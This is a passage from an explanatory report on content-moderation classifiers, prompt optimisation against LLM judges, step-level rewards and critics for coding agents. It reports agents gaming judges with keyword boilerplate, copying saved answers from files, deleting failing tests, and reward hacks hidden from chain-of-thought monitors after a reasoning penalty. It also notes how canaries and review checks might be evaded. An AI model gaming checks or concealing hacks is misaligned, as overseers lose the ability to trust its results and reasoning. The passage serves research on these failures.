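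Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, studied ordinary posts on a much larger scale, using 540,000 tweets in eight languages from a single day in September 2022. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet, and only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. At that rate, if a classifier caught 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, only about 19% of the tweets it flagged would be hateful.

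None of the classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested combined high precision with high recall. GPT-5.1, given instructions but no examples, caught most of the hate but with very low precision. Results were particularly poor for non-European languages. They were also worse for English than for several other European languages, so plentiful data evidently does not guarantee good results. The conventional classifiers' most common false positives were tweets with crude or aggressive language that did not attack a protected group.

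The conventional classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using classifiers to choose which tweets to review and having people make the decisions. In their simulation, as many moderators as Twitter reported would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. By contrast, Meta plans to automate 90% of reviews in some categories, though it reviews many kinds of violation that are easier to recognise than hate speech.

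*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages and found that they judge harm by the form of a message. Speakers of under-represented dialects therefore have more posts removed, because the systems classify their ordinary speech as harmful. The paper proposes that developers report the gap between the best-served and worst-served language communities as a main result. That figure would do much to resolve the dispute between Meta and its employees.

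Local data can narrow the gap. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier built for Singapore that covers English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil. It outperformed several commercial and open systems across 17 benchmarks, and Singapore's government uses it. But Singapore is one small country, and its government paid for the work. A company with users almost everywhere would need similar data for hundreds of communities.

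### Different models, different decisions

The choice of model also affects whose posts are removed. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared how models applied the same content policy to the same posts. On a set of moderated posts, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had an agreement score, called AC1, of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This means they labeled at least 11% of the posts differently. Making the instructions more or less detailed changed only 4–5% of a model's own labels. Meta's switch from Gemini to Muse Spark could therefore change decisions on many posts even if the company's rules stay the same.

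When two models disagreed, they also tended to rely on different rules. The correlation between how often Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 cited each rule was 0.87 for posts on which they agreed and 0.48 for the others. Two of the researchers independently judged which decision was better when the models disagreed, and they did not always agree. In one case, one researcher accepted both models' decisions while the other preferred Gemma 4's, so whether removing a post like that one counts as a mistake depends on who judges it.

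## Rewriting prompts to raise a judge's score

A company can also use a critic to improve a model's instructions while leaving its weights unchanged. This is prompt optimisation, a search for the system prompt with the highest average score on a set of example tasks:

Score(p) = average over the tasks x of r(x, M(p, x))

Here p is the prompt, M(p, x) is the model's reply to task x under that prompt, and r is the score from a critic or from a program that checks the reply. Best-of-n generates n replies to every request, whereas prompt search runs in advance, and the only extra computation per request is reading a longer prompt. Prompt search also suits companies that use a model through an API and cannot retrain it.

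### Predicting which prompt will work

An early method trained a reward model to choose a different prompt for each question. Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL*, started from the observation that no prompt is best for every arithmetic question. Their method, Prompt-OIRL, has three steps:

1. Collect results that already exist. Researchers who compare prompts record which questions a model got right under each one. Sun and colleagues used such logs for six known prompts, such as "Let's think step by step" and one that has three imaginary experts discuss the problem.
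2. Train a reward model to predict from a question and a prompt whether the main model's answer will be right. Its inputs are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the two texts, and it consists of many small decision trees, so it needs very little compute.
3. For a new question, score n candidate prompts and send the question to the main model with the highest-scoring one.

If the reward model predicts a 55% chance of success for a plain request, 72% for step-by-step reasoning and 64% for the three experts, the method uses step-by-step reasoning. This is best-of-n applied to prompts, and it needs only one reply from the main model. Choosing among 110 prompts for GPT-3.5 cost about $0.0006 per question, compared with about $0.10 for having GPT-3.5 answer with every prompt and then assess its own answers.

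With logs from only one prompt, the method's success rate was 24.3% higher than that prompt's. It was 8.8% higher than the best single prompt's when the logs came from several. Choosing only among the logged prompts did almost as well in the second case, so new prompts contributed little of the 8.8% gain.

The reward model's predictions were much worse on harder questions. For GPT-3.5 and familiar prompts, they were 96% accurate on two sets of simple word problems but only 66% accurate on GSM8K. Its precision on GSM8K was also 66%. A model that always predicts success has equal accuracy and precision, so this one may have learned little about which questions GPT-3.5 would fail. Even high accuracy can mislead, because a reward model can achieve it by identifying easy questions without predicting which prompt suits a given question. Landesberg found the same problem with judges.

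### Learning from written feedback

Prompt-OIRL reduces each attempt to right or wrong. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, also uses the text that an attempt produces, such as the model's reasoning, its searches and any error messages. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model can learn more from this text than from a score alone.

GEPA starts with one short prompt in its pool. In each cycle, it picks a prompt from the pool and runs the system with it on a few training tasks. A language model then rewrites the prompt to fix problems it finds in the records of those runs and the feedback on them. If the new version scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

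In one example, the starting prompt was just an instruction to produce a search query from a question and a summary of documents already found. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice on searching for missing information. For instance, if the summary gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the new prompt's advice was to search for the region.

GEPA keeps every prompt that is best on at least one validation task, unless another prompt does at least as well on every task and better on some. The aim is to avoid refining one approach until it stops improving. The table shows an invented example with three prompts.

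| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every task. It then picks the next prompt to rewrite at random, with each prompt's chance proportional to the number of tasks it leads, so A has a 75% chance and B has a 25% chance. A search that always rewrote the best prompt would ignore B and whatever made it good at task 4. In tests on four tasks with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt.

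Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model's weights. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (scored attempts) per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051.

| Task for Qwen3 8B | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
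| PUPA (delegating work without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA did best on tasks where the model lacked a strategy that could be explained in a paragraph, such as how to plan a second search. On competition mathematics, changing the model's weights worked better.

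### Later tests of GEPA

GEPA's reflection and varied pool may be unnecessary for many tasks. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested a much simpler search, in which a language model reads a few random examples, writes a prompt and keeps that prompt if it beats the best so far on validation tasks. On GPT-4.1 mini, this search matched GEPA's average over the same six benchmarks with 55% fewer rollouts. GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA, but the simple search made up the difference on other tasks. The comparison used a single run, and Chen gave the simple search a much larger budget on HoVer after a small one produced weak results.

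Two other methods improve on GEPA's search. *AdaGEPA* (2026) adaptively chooses which feedback to use. With half of GEPA's rollouts, it found prompts that scored 7.7 points higher on new dialogues and 5.2 points higher on dialogues involving unfamiliar services. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) let Claude Sonnet 4.6 plan the whole search, which beat GEPA on every task tested with the same number of calls to the model being improved.

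GEPA's gains also depend on the task. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tried it on two newer reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On MATH-500, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. On HotpotQA, it made no significant difference to DeepSeek's performance and kept the original one-line prompt for Qwen. This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because this version of HotpotQA supplied the documents, so the models did not have to search for them.

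For DeepSeek, part of the gain on MATH-500 came from writing answers in the format the marking program expected. GEPA's prompt included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a particular format. This is useful if people need that format, but it does not improve the mathematics.

Small validation gains can also be luck. If a search tests k candidates on n tasks and none is really better than the original, the best of them will still appear better by roughly

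(σ / √n) × √(2 × log k)

where σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between a candidate's score and the original's. This is the winner's curse that affects best-of-n, with prompts in place of replies. In DeepSeek's HotpotQA run, nine candidates, 100 tasks and a σ of 0.181 give 3.8 points, so the observed gain of 1.3 meant little, and it disappeared on new tasks. The formula is only a rough guide because successive rewrites resemble each other. Giummarra and colleagues also tested another optimiser, SkillOpt, which raised Qwen's HotpotQA score by 15.6 points on the tasks used to select its edits and lowered it by 3.2 on new ones.

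### What judges overrate

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check, so companies use a judge to score the replies, and the search can then exploit the judge's biases. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) cites studies in which judges gave longer replies higher scores regardless of quality, favoured replies that appeared earlier and preferred their own text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) notes that judges' scores also depend on sentiment. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) adds that a judge may favour particular families of models.

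Self-preference is the hardest of these to measure. A judge may prefer its own text because that text is better, and *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that this makes bias difficult to separate from quality.

Small biases matter in a prompt search because one instruction can trigger them in every reply. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to its grade for every 100 extra words. An instruction to answer in detail adds 200 words to each reply and raises the average grade by 0.2. A rule that improves one reply in ten by 0.5 raises the average by only 0.05, so the search selects the instruction that pads every reply. Testing on more tasks does not fix this, because the bias is the same in all of them.

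Some optimised prompts game the criteria. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) call this prompt hacking. For example, if a task asks for at least 300 words, an optimiser might demand 500 to be sure of passing. A separate judge flagged prompt hacking in 86% of the prompts from TextGrad, an established optimiser, and 37% of those from PrefPO, which has a judge compare pairs of outputs. PrefPO's own judge sees only the outputs, not the prompts. TextGrad passed slightly more of the tests, 84.5% against 82.4%, but its prompts grew to as much as 14.7 times their original length. Because the hacking rates depend on a language model's verdicts, the difference between them is more informative than either figure.

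Judges can also mistake a serious fault for a strength. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a code library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised its "defensive" error handling. In a contract review, an agent correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed the agent for not mentioning a stray semicolon. Judges have this weakness in training too. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning easily exploits judges that mark school mathematics without having seen example verdicts, and that the solutions that fooled them were ordinary wrong ones.

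### A production loop that optimised the wrong thing

Wahi, a research engineer, ran automated prompt searches for several months in 2026 on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. Some searches rewrote an agent's prompt to raise its score from a judge, and others rewrote a judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings.

In an early prototype of the second kind, the optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the program that read its output silently entered a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points on the five-point scale, and the system selected the prompt without a rubric as the winner.

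A constant can beat a real judge in this way because ratings near the middle keep the average error low. Suppose people rate five projects 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2, and a judge gives them 4, 4, 5, 3 and 3. The judge is off by 1.0 on average, while giving every project a 3 is off by only 0.6, even though it doesn't distinguish better projects from worse ones. Checking whether the ratings differed between projects would have exposed the fault.

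Another search rewrote the prompt for an agent that explained why contract clauses broke the rules. A judge compared each explanation with one by a human reviewer and gave weight to certain terms. The new prompt required the agent to begin every explanation with a set passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses.

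Errors in the reference answers damaged the prompt more directly. A software bug had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant, including one without mandatory tax clauses. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, it was marked wrong, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In other runs, agents with access to files found saved results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 contract cases, but only 68.1% when Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools.

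Improving the judge itself was difficult. After tuning on 15 code projects, a judge matched the reference rating exactly on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of all 54 projects. If the 54 included those 15, the judge matched the rating on 12 of the 15 and on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting is the obvious explanation, but the labels may have contributed, because senior engineers had rated 15 of the projects and a model calibrated to their ratings had labelled the other 39.

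Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not improve agreement. It rose from 42.6% to 51.9% only when the judge had to write its reasons before its score rather than after. Wahi attributes this to judges inventing reasons to support a score they have already given. The improvement is plausible, but it amounts to five of 54 projects, measured in single runs.

### Checks that outrank the judge

Wahi responded by taking the final decision away from the judge. In the revised system, one model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change to the prompt and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of them can open files or apply the change. A coordinating agent does that, and only after the draft passes fixed checks written as ordinary code.

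These checks limit the number of edits and added examples, look for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the new prompt still produces output in the required form. A change that fails a check is rejected even if the Teacher approved it. After applying a change, the system reruns the training cases and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

The system also keeps some cases away from the models that write and review changes, and reports only the overall pass rate on them. Wahi skipped this step for suites of fewer than 20 cases. The system also uses canary cases, whose reference answers are deliberately wrong. An honest agent should fail them, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. The idea came from an accidental error in one of the 47 contract cases, which listed a harmless full stop as a fatal violation. The agents that had copied saved answers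 were exposed because they passed that case too.

The fixed checks and reruns stopped or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds. Six of these had passed both the fixed checks and the Teacher before they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total somewhat overstates the system's success because it includes the gutted prompt, which Wahi says only a human audit caught, and two drafts that followed the limits given to the optimiser but broke stricter limits in the code.

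The remedies would not reliably have stopped the vocabulary trick. The trick broke no formatting rule and raised the pass rate, so the rerun would have shown the same false improvement, as would new cases graded by the same judge. Detecting the trick requires a different measure, such as the share of faulty clauses the agent finds. Wahi lists three kinds of failure that no fixed check addresses, including judges that rank trivial faults above serious ones and judges that reject sound reasoning expressed in unfamiliar words.

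The scan for file-reading instructions detects only known phrases, and an agent could fail a canary on purpose. The optimiser also gets up to three attempts to pass the Teacher's review and retains the Teacher's objections, so it may learn to write drafts that pass the review instead of better ones.

This is one practitioner's field report. The test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, most had fewer than 20, and all the models came from one family. The best evidence that a gain carried over to unseen cases comes from the largest suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 others. The report shows that such failures happen in real use, but not how often.

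### Testing on new topics

Lumer, Sen and colleagues used a much larger test set in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (October 2026). They used GEPA to improve an agent that searches a collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. Judges checked whether the answer was correct and whether each source was relevant and supported the claim. A wrong answer scored 0 even if its citations were good.

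GEPA had 24 questions for training and 24 for validation. The final test had 500 questions on 254 topics, none of which appeared in the other two sets, so facts memorised from the training questions could not raise the result. The team ran the whole search three times with different random seeds.

| Run | Gain on validation questions | Gain on new topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
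| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

The average gain on new topics was 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gain was statistically significant in every run. In the first run, the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The simple rules behind the improvement were to give the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, check that the page supports the claim, and cite only pages in the collection. A prompt with only rules like these achieved slightly more than half of the gain on 100 questions, which are too few for a precise estimate.

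Nearly half of the winning prompt in the first run was a list of training questions with their answers. Lumer and colleagues expected this list to explain why validation gains were so much larger, but found that it added almost nothing to the score. Even on the 24 training questions, the gain was only 0.090. That estimate is imprecise because there were so few questions. If scores vary as much as in the main test, its 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.22. The better evidence is that the share of correct answers on those questions stayed at 92%. The agent could already find most of the answers, so listing them could add little.

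The more likely cause is the winner's curse. The formula from Giummarra and colleagues gives a false gain of about 0.12 for this run, based on six rewritten prompts, 24 questions and a standard deviation of 0.32 taken from the main test. The actual difference between the two gains was also 0.12. The close match is partly luck, since the differences in the other runs were 0.16 and 0.03.

The form of the feedback mattered more than its precision. The score on new topics rose by 0.075 when the optimiser received separate comments on links, relevance and factual support, but fell by 0.021 when it received one combined number. Having the judges score everything three times did not increase the gain. Each version had only two runs, but the result supports the idea behind GEPA that an optimiser can learn what to fix from written feedback.

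The agent, the optimiser and the judges were all OpenAI models, so self-preference could have inflated the results. Two small checks were reassuring. When the team had Claude Opus 4.8 regrade 12 test questions, the gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 under the OpenAI judges. One of the researchers also checked 48 citations by hand and agreed with the main judge of factual support 80% of the time.

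### Weights, selection and prompts

A critic's errors can thus enter a system through training, best-of-n or a prompt. Wahi compares the three in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a second paper from September 2026.

| | Weights | Selection | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score changes | The model's parameters | Which reply the user gets | The instructions the model reads |
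| What people can inspect | Numbers that are hard to interpret | The candidate replies and their scores | The text and every edit to it |
| How to undo it | Restore an earlier model | Switch off the selection | Restore the earlier text |
| Where a shortcut takes effect | All later replies | Each reply separately | All later replies under that prompt |

A prompt is the easiest of the three to read and roll back. Anyone who opened the deep-research agent's prompt could see the list of memorised answers, whereas finding the same facts in a model's weights would require research. But a shortcut in a shared prompt affects every later answer, rather than just one as a bad best-of-n choice does.

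People can read a prompt and still fail to predict its effects. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for harmless-looking additions that made a model perform worse. Remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began ending its replies with the words "final answer" instead of a number.

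For the same reason, a limit on edits is a weaker safeguard than a KL penalty. If a critic's errors all lie within a range of width M, the average amount by which it overrates replies can grow by at most

M × √(KL / 2)

where KL is the divergence from the original model. With M = 1 and a divergence of 0.08 nats, the limit is 0.2. A cap on the number of edited lines provides no such guarantee, since one line can change the model's behaviour completely.

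Wahi finds no general ranking of the three by risk, because the risk of each depends on which replies the critic overrates. In a calculation with five possible replies, the original model has an average true quality of 0.31. If the critic overrates rare, poor replies, best-of-n with many draws lowers quality to about 0.10, while a limited adjustment that stands in for a prompt change raises it to 0.60. If the critic overrates a poor reply that is already common, the same kind of adjustment lowers quality to 0.04. The calculation uses formulas instead of real prompts, but it shows that a small change can do great harm when the critic overrates poor replies that the model already gives often.

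Experiments do not settle the ranking either. Wahi cites work by Liu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning found more loopholes than methods that did not change the weights. The factor was 25 in an example about social media engagement, and Wahi warns against applying it elsewhere.

Many systems combine prompt rewriting, best-of-n sampling and training, so an exploit can pass from one to the next. For example, a prompt that encourages confident wording makes unsupported claims more common, and best-of-n sampling then picks the most confident reply. If a developer trains the next model on the selected replies, it learns to make unsupported claims, and restoring the old prompt would no longer stop it.

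## Rewarding an agent step by step during training

An agent that repairs a bug in a large program may search files, edit code and run tests for hundreds of steps before it submits its work. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, it then gets a single reward, 1 if the repair passes the project's tests and 0 if it fails. Developers can add a critic that scores individual steps, which gives the agent earlier feedback on which ones helped. The extra scores can make learning much faster, but they also give the agent more ways to get reward without fixing the bug.

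### Why one reward at the end teaches slowly

A single reward for a whole attempt does not show which steps earned it. GRPO, the algorithm GEPA was compared with, runs several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If a 200-step attempt does better than average, GRPO makes all 200 steps more likely, including the ones that didn't help. Useful steps stand out only over many attempts, because they appear more often in the successful ones.

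Suppose reading the error log first raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. The developer needs about 200 attempts with the step and 200 without it for that difference to reach two standard errors. If the step adds only one percentage point, the developer needs about 20,000 of each. Most steps in a long attempt probably matter no more than that.

The agent also learns nothing from GRPO on a hard task if every attempt in the group fails, because each attempt's reward then equals the group's average. If the agent succeeds 1% of the time and the developer runs 64 attempts, there is a 53% chance that all of them fail.

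PPO, an older algorithm, trains a value function alongside the agent to predict the reward still to come at every token. Besta and colleagues explain that this assigns credit to individual tokens more faithfully than GRPO, but that the extra model doubles the training compute and uses a lot of memory. Many recent systems don't use a value function.

### Counting successes from each step

A process reward model scores the steps themselves, and it needs labelled steps to learn from. People can mark the lines of a mathematical solution as right or wrong. Few could tell whether opening a certain file at step 140 of a software repair was a good idea. Developers can get labels without human judgement by running the task onward. They save the state of the task after a step, let the agent continue from there n times, and count the successes:

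V(s) ≈ successes / n

The state s is the files as they stand plus everything the agent has read and written so far, and V(s) is the agent's chance of finishing the task from s. A step's contribution is V after the step minus V before it. The table shows a made-up example of a repair, with 16 continuations from each point.

| Step | Successes out of 16 | V afterwards | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
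| (start) | 4 | 0.25 | |
| Reads the error log | 8 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Edits the wrong file | 2 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| Undoes the edit | 8 | 0.50 | +0.375 |
| Corrects the faulty line | 14 | 0.875 | +0.375 |

If the repair passed, a reward at the end would treat the second step as generously as the fourth.

These labels are noisy and take a lot of computation to produce. With 16 continuations per step, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.125, and the contribution of reading the error log is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero. Labelling every step of a 200-step attempt takes 3,200 continuations, or 320,000 agent steps if the continuations average 100 steps each.

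Developers label a limited number of steps with the share of continuations that succeeded, then train a model to predict that share. The loss is the same binary cross-entropy as for Anthropic's output classifier, with this share as the label instead of 0 or 1. The trained model evens out some of the noise in the labels because it learns from many similar states, and it can score a new step without running any continuations. But Besta and colleagues warn that process reward models are difficult to train and that running them at many steps can add a lot of computation. They also cite Math-Shepherd, a process reward model for mathematics whose step-level rewards improved results on GSM8K and MATH.

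Each label depends on the agent that ran the continuations as well as on the step. A weak agent may fail because it cannot follow up an excellent step, and labels from an earlier version of the agent may no longer fit the current one. Developers also need to be able to save and restart the task, which is easy when the agent is working on a folder of code but impossible once it has sent an email.

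*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) deals with outdated labels by training the process reward model and the agent in turns, a method called AgentPRM. The agent attempts the tasks, the outcomes provide labels for the reward model, and the agent trains against that model before the cycle repeats. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, agents with 3 billion parameters trained this way outperformed agents based on GPT-4o, a far more capable general model. ALFWorld is a favourable test because it has a clear goal and far fewer steps than most software work.

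Xi and colleagues (2025) gave the same name to a different method, which reduces the need for continuations by training each step's score partly on the score of the next step. They reported that it used compute more than eight times as efficiently as earlier methods. For software, *SWE-TRACE* (2026) combines a rubric-based process reward model with extra computation when the agent is in use.

### Bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged

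Rewarding individual steps can teach an agent to do something other than the intended task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes how other researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

A coding agent can exploit a step-by-step reward if it gets a bonus of 1 for every test run that passes. Finishing the repair earns 1 once, while running a passing test 100 times earns 100. Because the number of runs is unlimited, the agent maximises its reward by never finishing.

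Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add bonuses without this effect. The developer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, and pays a bonus for moving from state s to state s′:

Bonus = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the bonus is the change in potential. If the potential is the share of tests that the code passes, an edit that raises the share from 0.4 to 0.6 earns 0.2. An edit that lowers it back to 0.4 loses 0.2, so the two edits together earn nothing. Rerunning the tests without changing the code also earns nothing.

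Over an attempt of T steps, the potentials in between cancel out:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential is the same for every attempt at a task, so it cannot influence the agent's choices. The final potential could, because an agent that gives up with 90% of the tests passing would get more reward than one that gives up with 40%, although both repairs have failed. To prevent this, the developer sets the potential to 0 once the attempt is over. An attempt that starts at 0.4, climbs to 0.9 and stops there gains 0.5 and then loses 0.9, for a total of −0.4. An attempt that stops immediately also gets −0.4. Since the bonuses add the same total to every attempt, they don't change which behaviour is best.

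If the total never changes, the bonuses can only help through their timing. An algorithm that gives more weight to the rewards that come soon after a step can credit that step with the change it caused. One that only compares the total reward of each attempt, as the basic version of GRPO does, would gain nothing from them.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any bonus not of this form, there is some environment in which adding it changes the best behaviour. They suggest that a good choice of potential is the value of a state under the best behaviour. Process reward models learn to predict success rates, which approximate this value but are based on the current agent instead of the best one.

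### Why learned step scores usually lack the guarantee

The guarantee holds when the reward for each step is the change in a potential, but many critics grade each step and the training adds up the grades. Suppose a judge grades steps from 0 to 1 for how sensible they look. A rambling attempt with 300 steps and an average grade of 0.7 collects 210 points, while an efficient one with 50 steps and an average of 0.9 collects 45. A final reward of 1 for a working repair hardly changes either total. Capping the grades, as some developers cap chat rewards, would not help much, because the cap applies to each step and the agent can still raise its total by taking more steps.

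Rewarding the change in the grade fixes this only if the grade describes the state of the task. A judge that favors careful planning may give an agent a high grade each time it announces a plan, even one it has announced before. A developer may also leave the final potential in place so that a nearly finished repair earns partial credit, which can be sensible but changes the goal.

Even a correct potential only preserves the behaviour that the final reward favours, including any that exploits its flaws. If an agent deletes the failing tests, a form of the tampering that Wang and colleagues describe, the share of tests passed jumps to 1. If the final check accepts the result, deleting tests was already the best behaviour before the developer added any bonus, and the bonus just leads the agent to it faster.

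The guarantee also covers only the best possible behaviour, which real training may never reach. A misleading potential can steer an agent in the wrong direction for longer than the developer is willing to fund.

### A critic that selects well and trains badly

A critic that scores each attempt once, at the end, cannot reward an agent for going round in circles. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built such a critic for coding agents at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It reads the full record of an attempt and answers YES if it thinks the agent solved the problem and NO if not. The score is the probability of YES relative to both answers:

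r = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

Unit tests can do a similar job, but a pass or fail result does not distinguish an attempt that nearly worked from any other failed attempt. Tests from public software projects are also often too specific, and sometimes unrelated to the problem. The critic gives a graded score without running any code. However, Shum and colleagues labelled its training examples by whether the agent's changes made failing tests pass, so the critic can learn the tests' mistakes.

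The finished critic has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them at a time. The team tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with 32 attempts at each. Choosing the attempt that the critic scored highest raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. In reinforcement learning, the critic raised the success rate by 3 percentage points compared with feedback from tests alone.

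When the team used two small early versions of the critic to pick attempts, critic A improved the success rate by 4.7 points and critic B by 4.5. But when the team used each as a reward, training with A went smoothly, while training with B was unstable and eventually collapsed.

In an invented example of how this can happen, an agent makes four attempts at a task, and only the first is correct. The table gives each critic's scores and how far each score is from the group average. GRPO uses these differences to update the agent.

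| Attempt | Critic A | Difference from average | Critic B | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.90 | +0.58 | 0.90 | +0.24 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.85 | +0.19 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0.10 | −0.23 | 0.80 | +0.14 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0.10 | −0.23 | 0.10 | −0.56 |

Both critics pick the correct attempt, which is all that selection requires. Training uses all the scores, and critic B's scores make two of the wrong attempts more likely.

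Shum and colleagues therefore recommend two further measurements. The first, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's. The second is calibration, which is poor if, for example, attempts scored 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time. A's calibration error, by the usual measure, was a third of B's.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one pair of critics that differed in both respects, so it is unclear which difference mattered more. The team also calculated AUC over attempts at all 500 problems together. A critic can do well on that measure by recognising easy problems, the weakness Landesberg found in judges, but this would not help an algorithm that compares attempts at the same problem. Such an algorithm would also not be affected by a calibration error that raised every score by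 the same amount. A critic's ability to separate good and bad attempts at one problem probably matters most.

Selection and calibration also diverged in the later experiments, which varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts in the training data. When picking among attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, a critic trained on one success for every four failures achieved a success rate of 71.8%, slightly better than the 71.0% for one trained on two successes for every failure. But its calibration error was 0.299, compared with 0.121 for the other critic, so a developer who looked only at selection would have chosen the critic with less reliable scores.

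More training data improved both selection and calibration, up to a point. Critics trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts sometimes made worse choices as the number of candidates grew, the same overoptimisation seen in best-of-n. Selection improved up to about 25,000 training attempts and only a little after that. Calibration benefited from more data than that. A critic trained on 500 attempts had a calibration error of 0.481, seven times that of one trained on 100,000.

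### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

An agent usually writes out its reasoning, often called its chain of thought, before it acts. This reasoning can help people catch cheating, because an agent that is about to cheat may write that it is going to. Developers may be tempted to penalise such passages during training.

Google did this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts also fell on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures:

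| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% drop is in suspicious words, not in shortcuts. Suppose there were initially 100 hacks and that hacks increased by 26%, like the features associated with them. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80, or only about 10%. Anyone who monitored this run by looking for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, even though the solutions pointed to an increase.

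Hacking-related words declined in the first run but stayed roughly constant in a similar run where Google removed "thought visibility", the grader's access to the reasoning. The penalty in the first run thus appears to have come from grading with that access. The runs were small and the features of solutions are an indirect measure, so the exact percentages may not carry over to large models.

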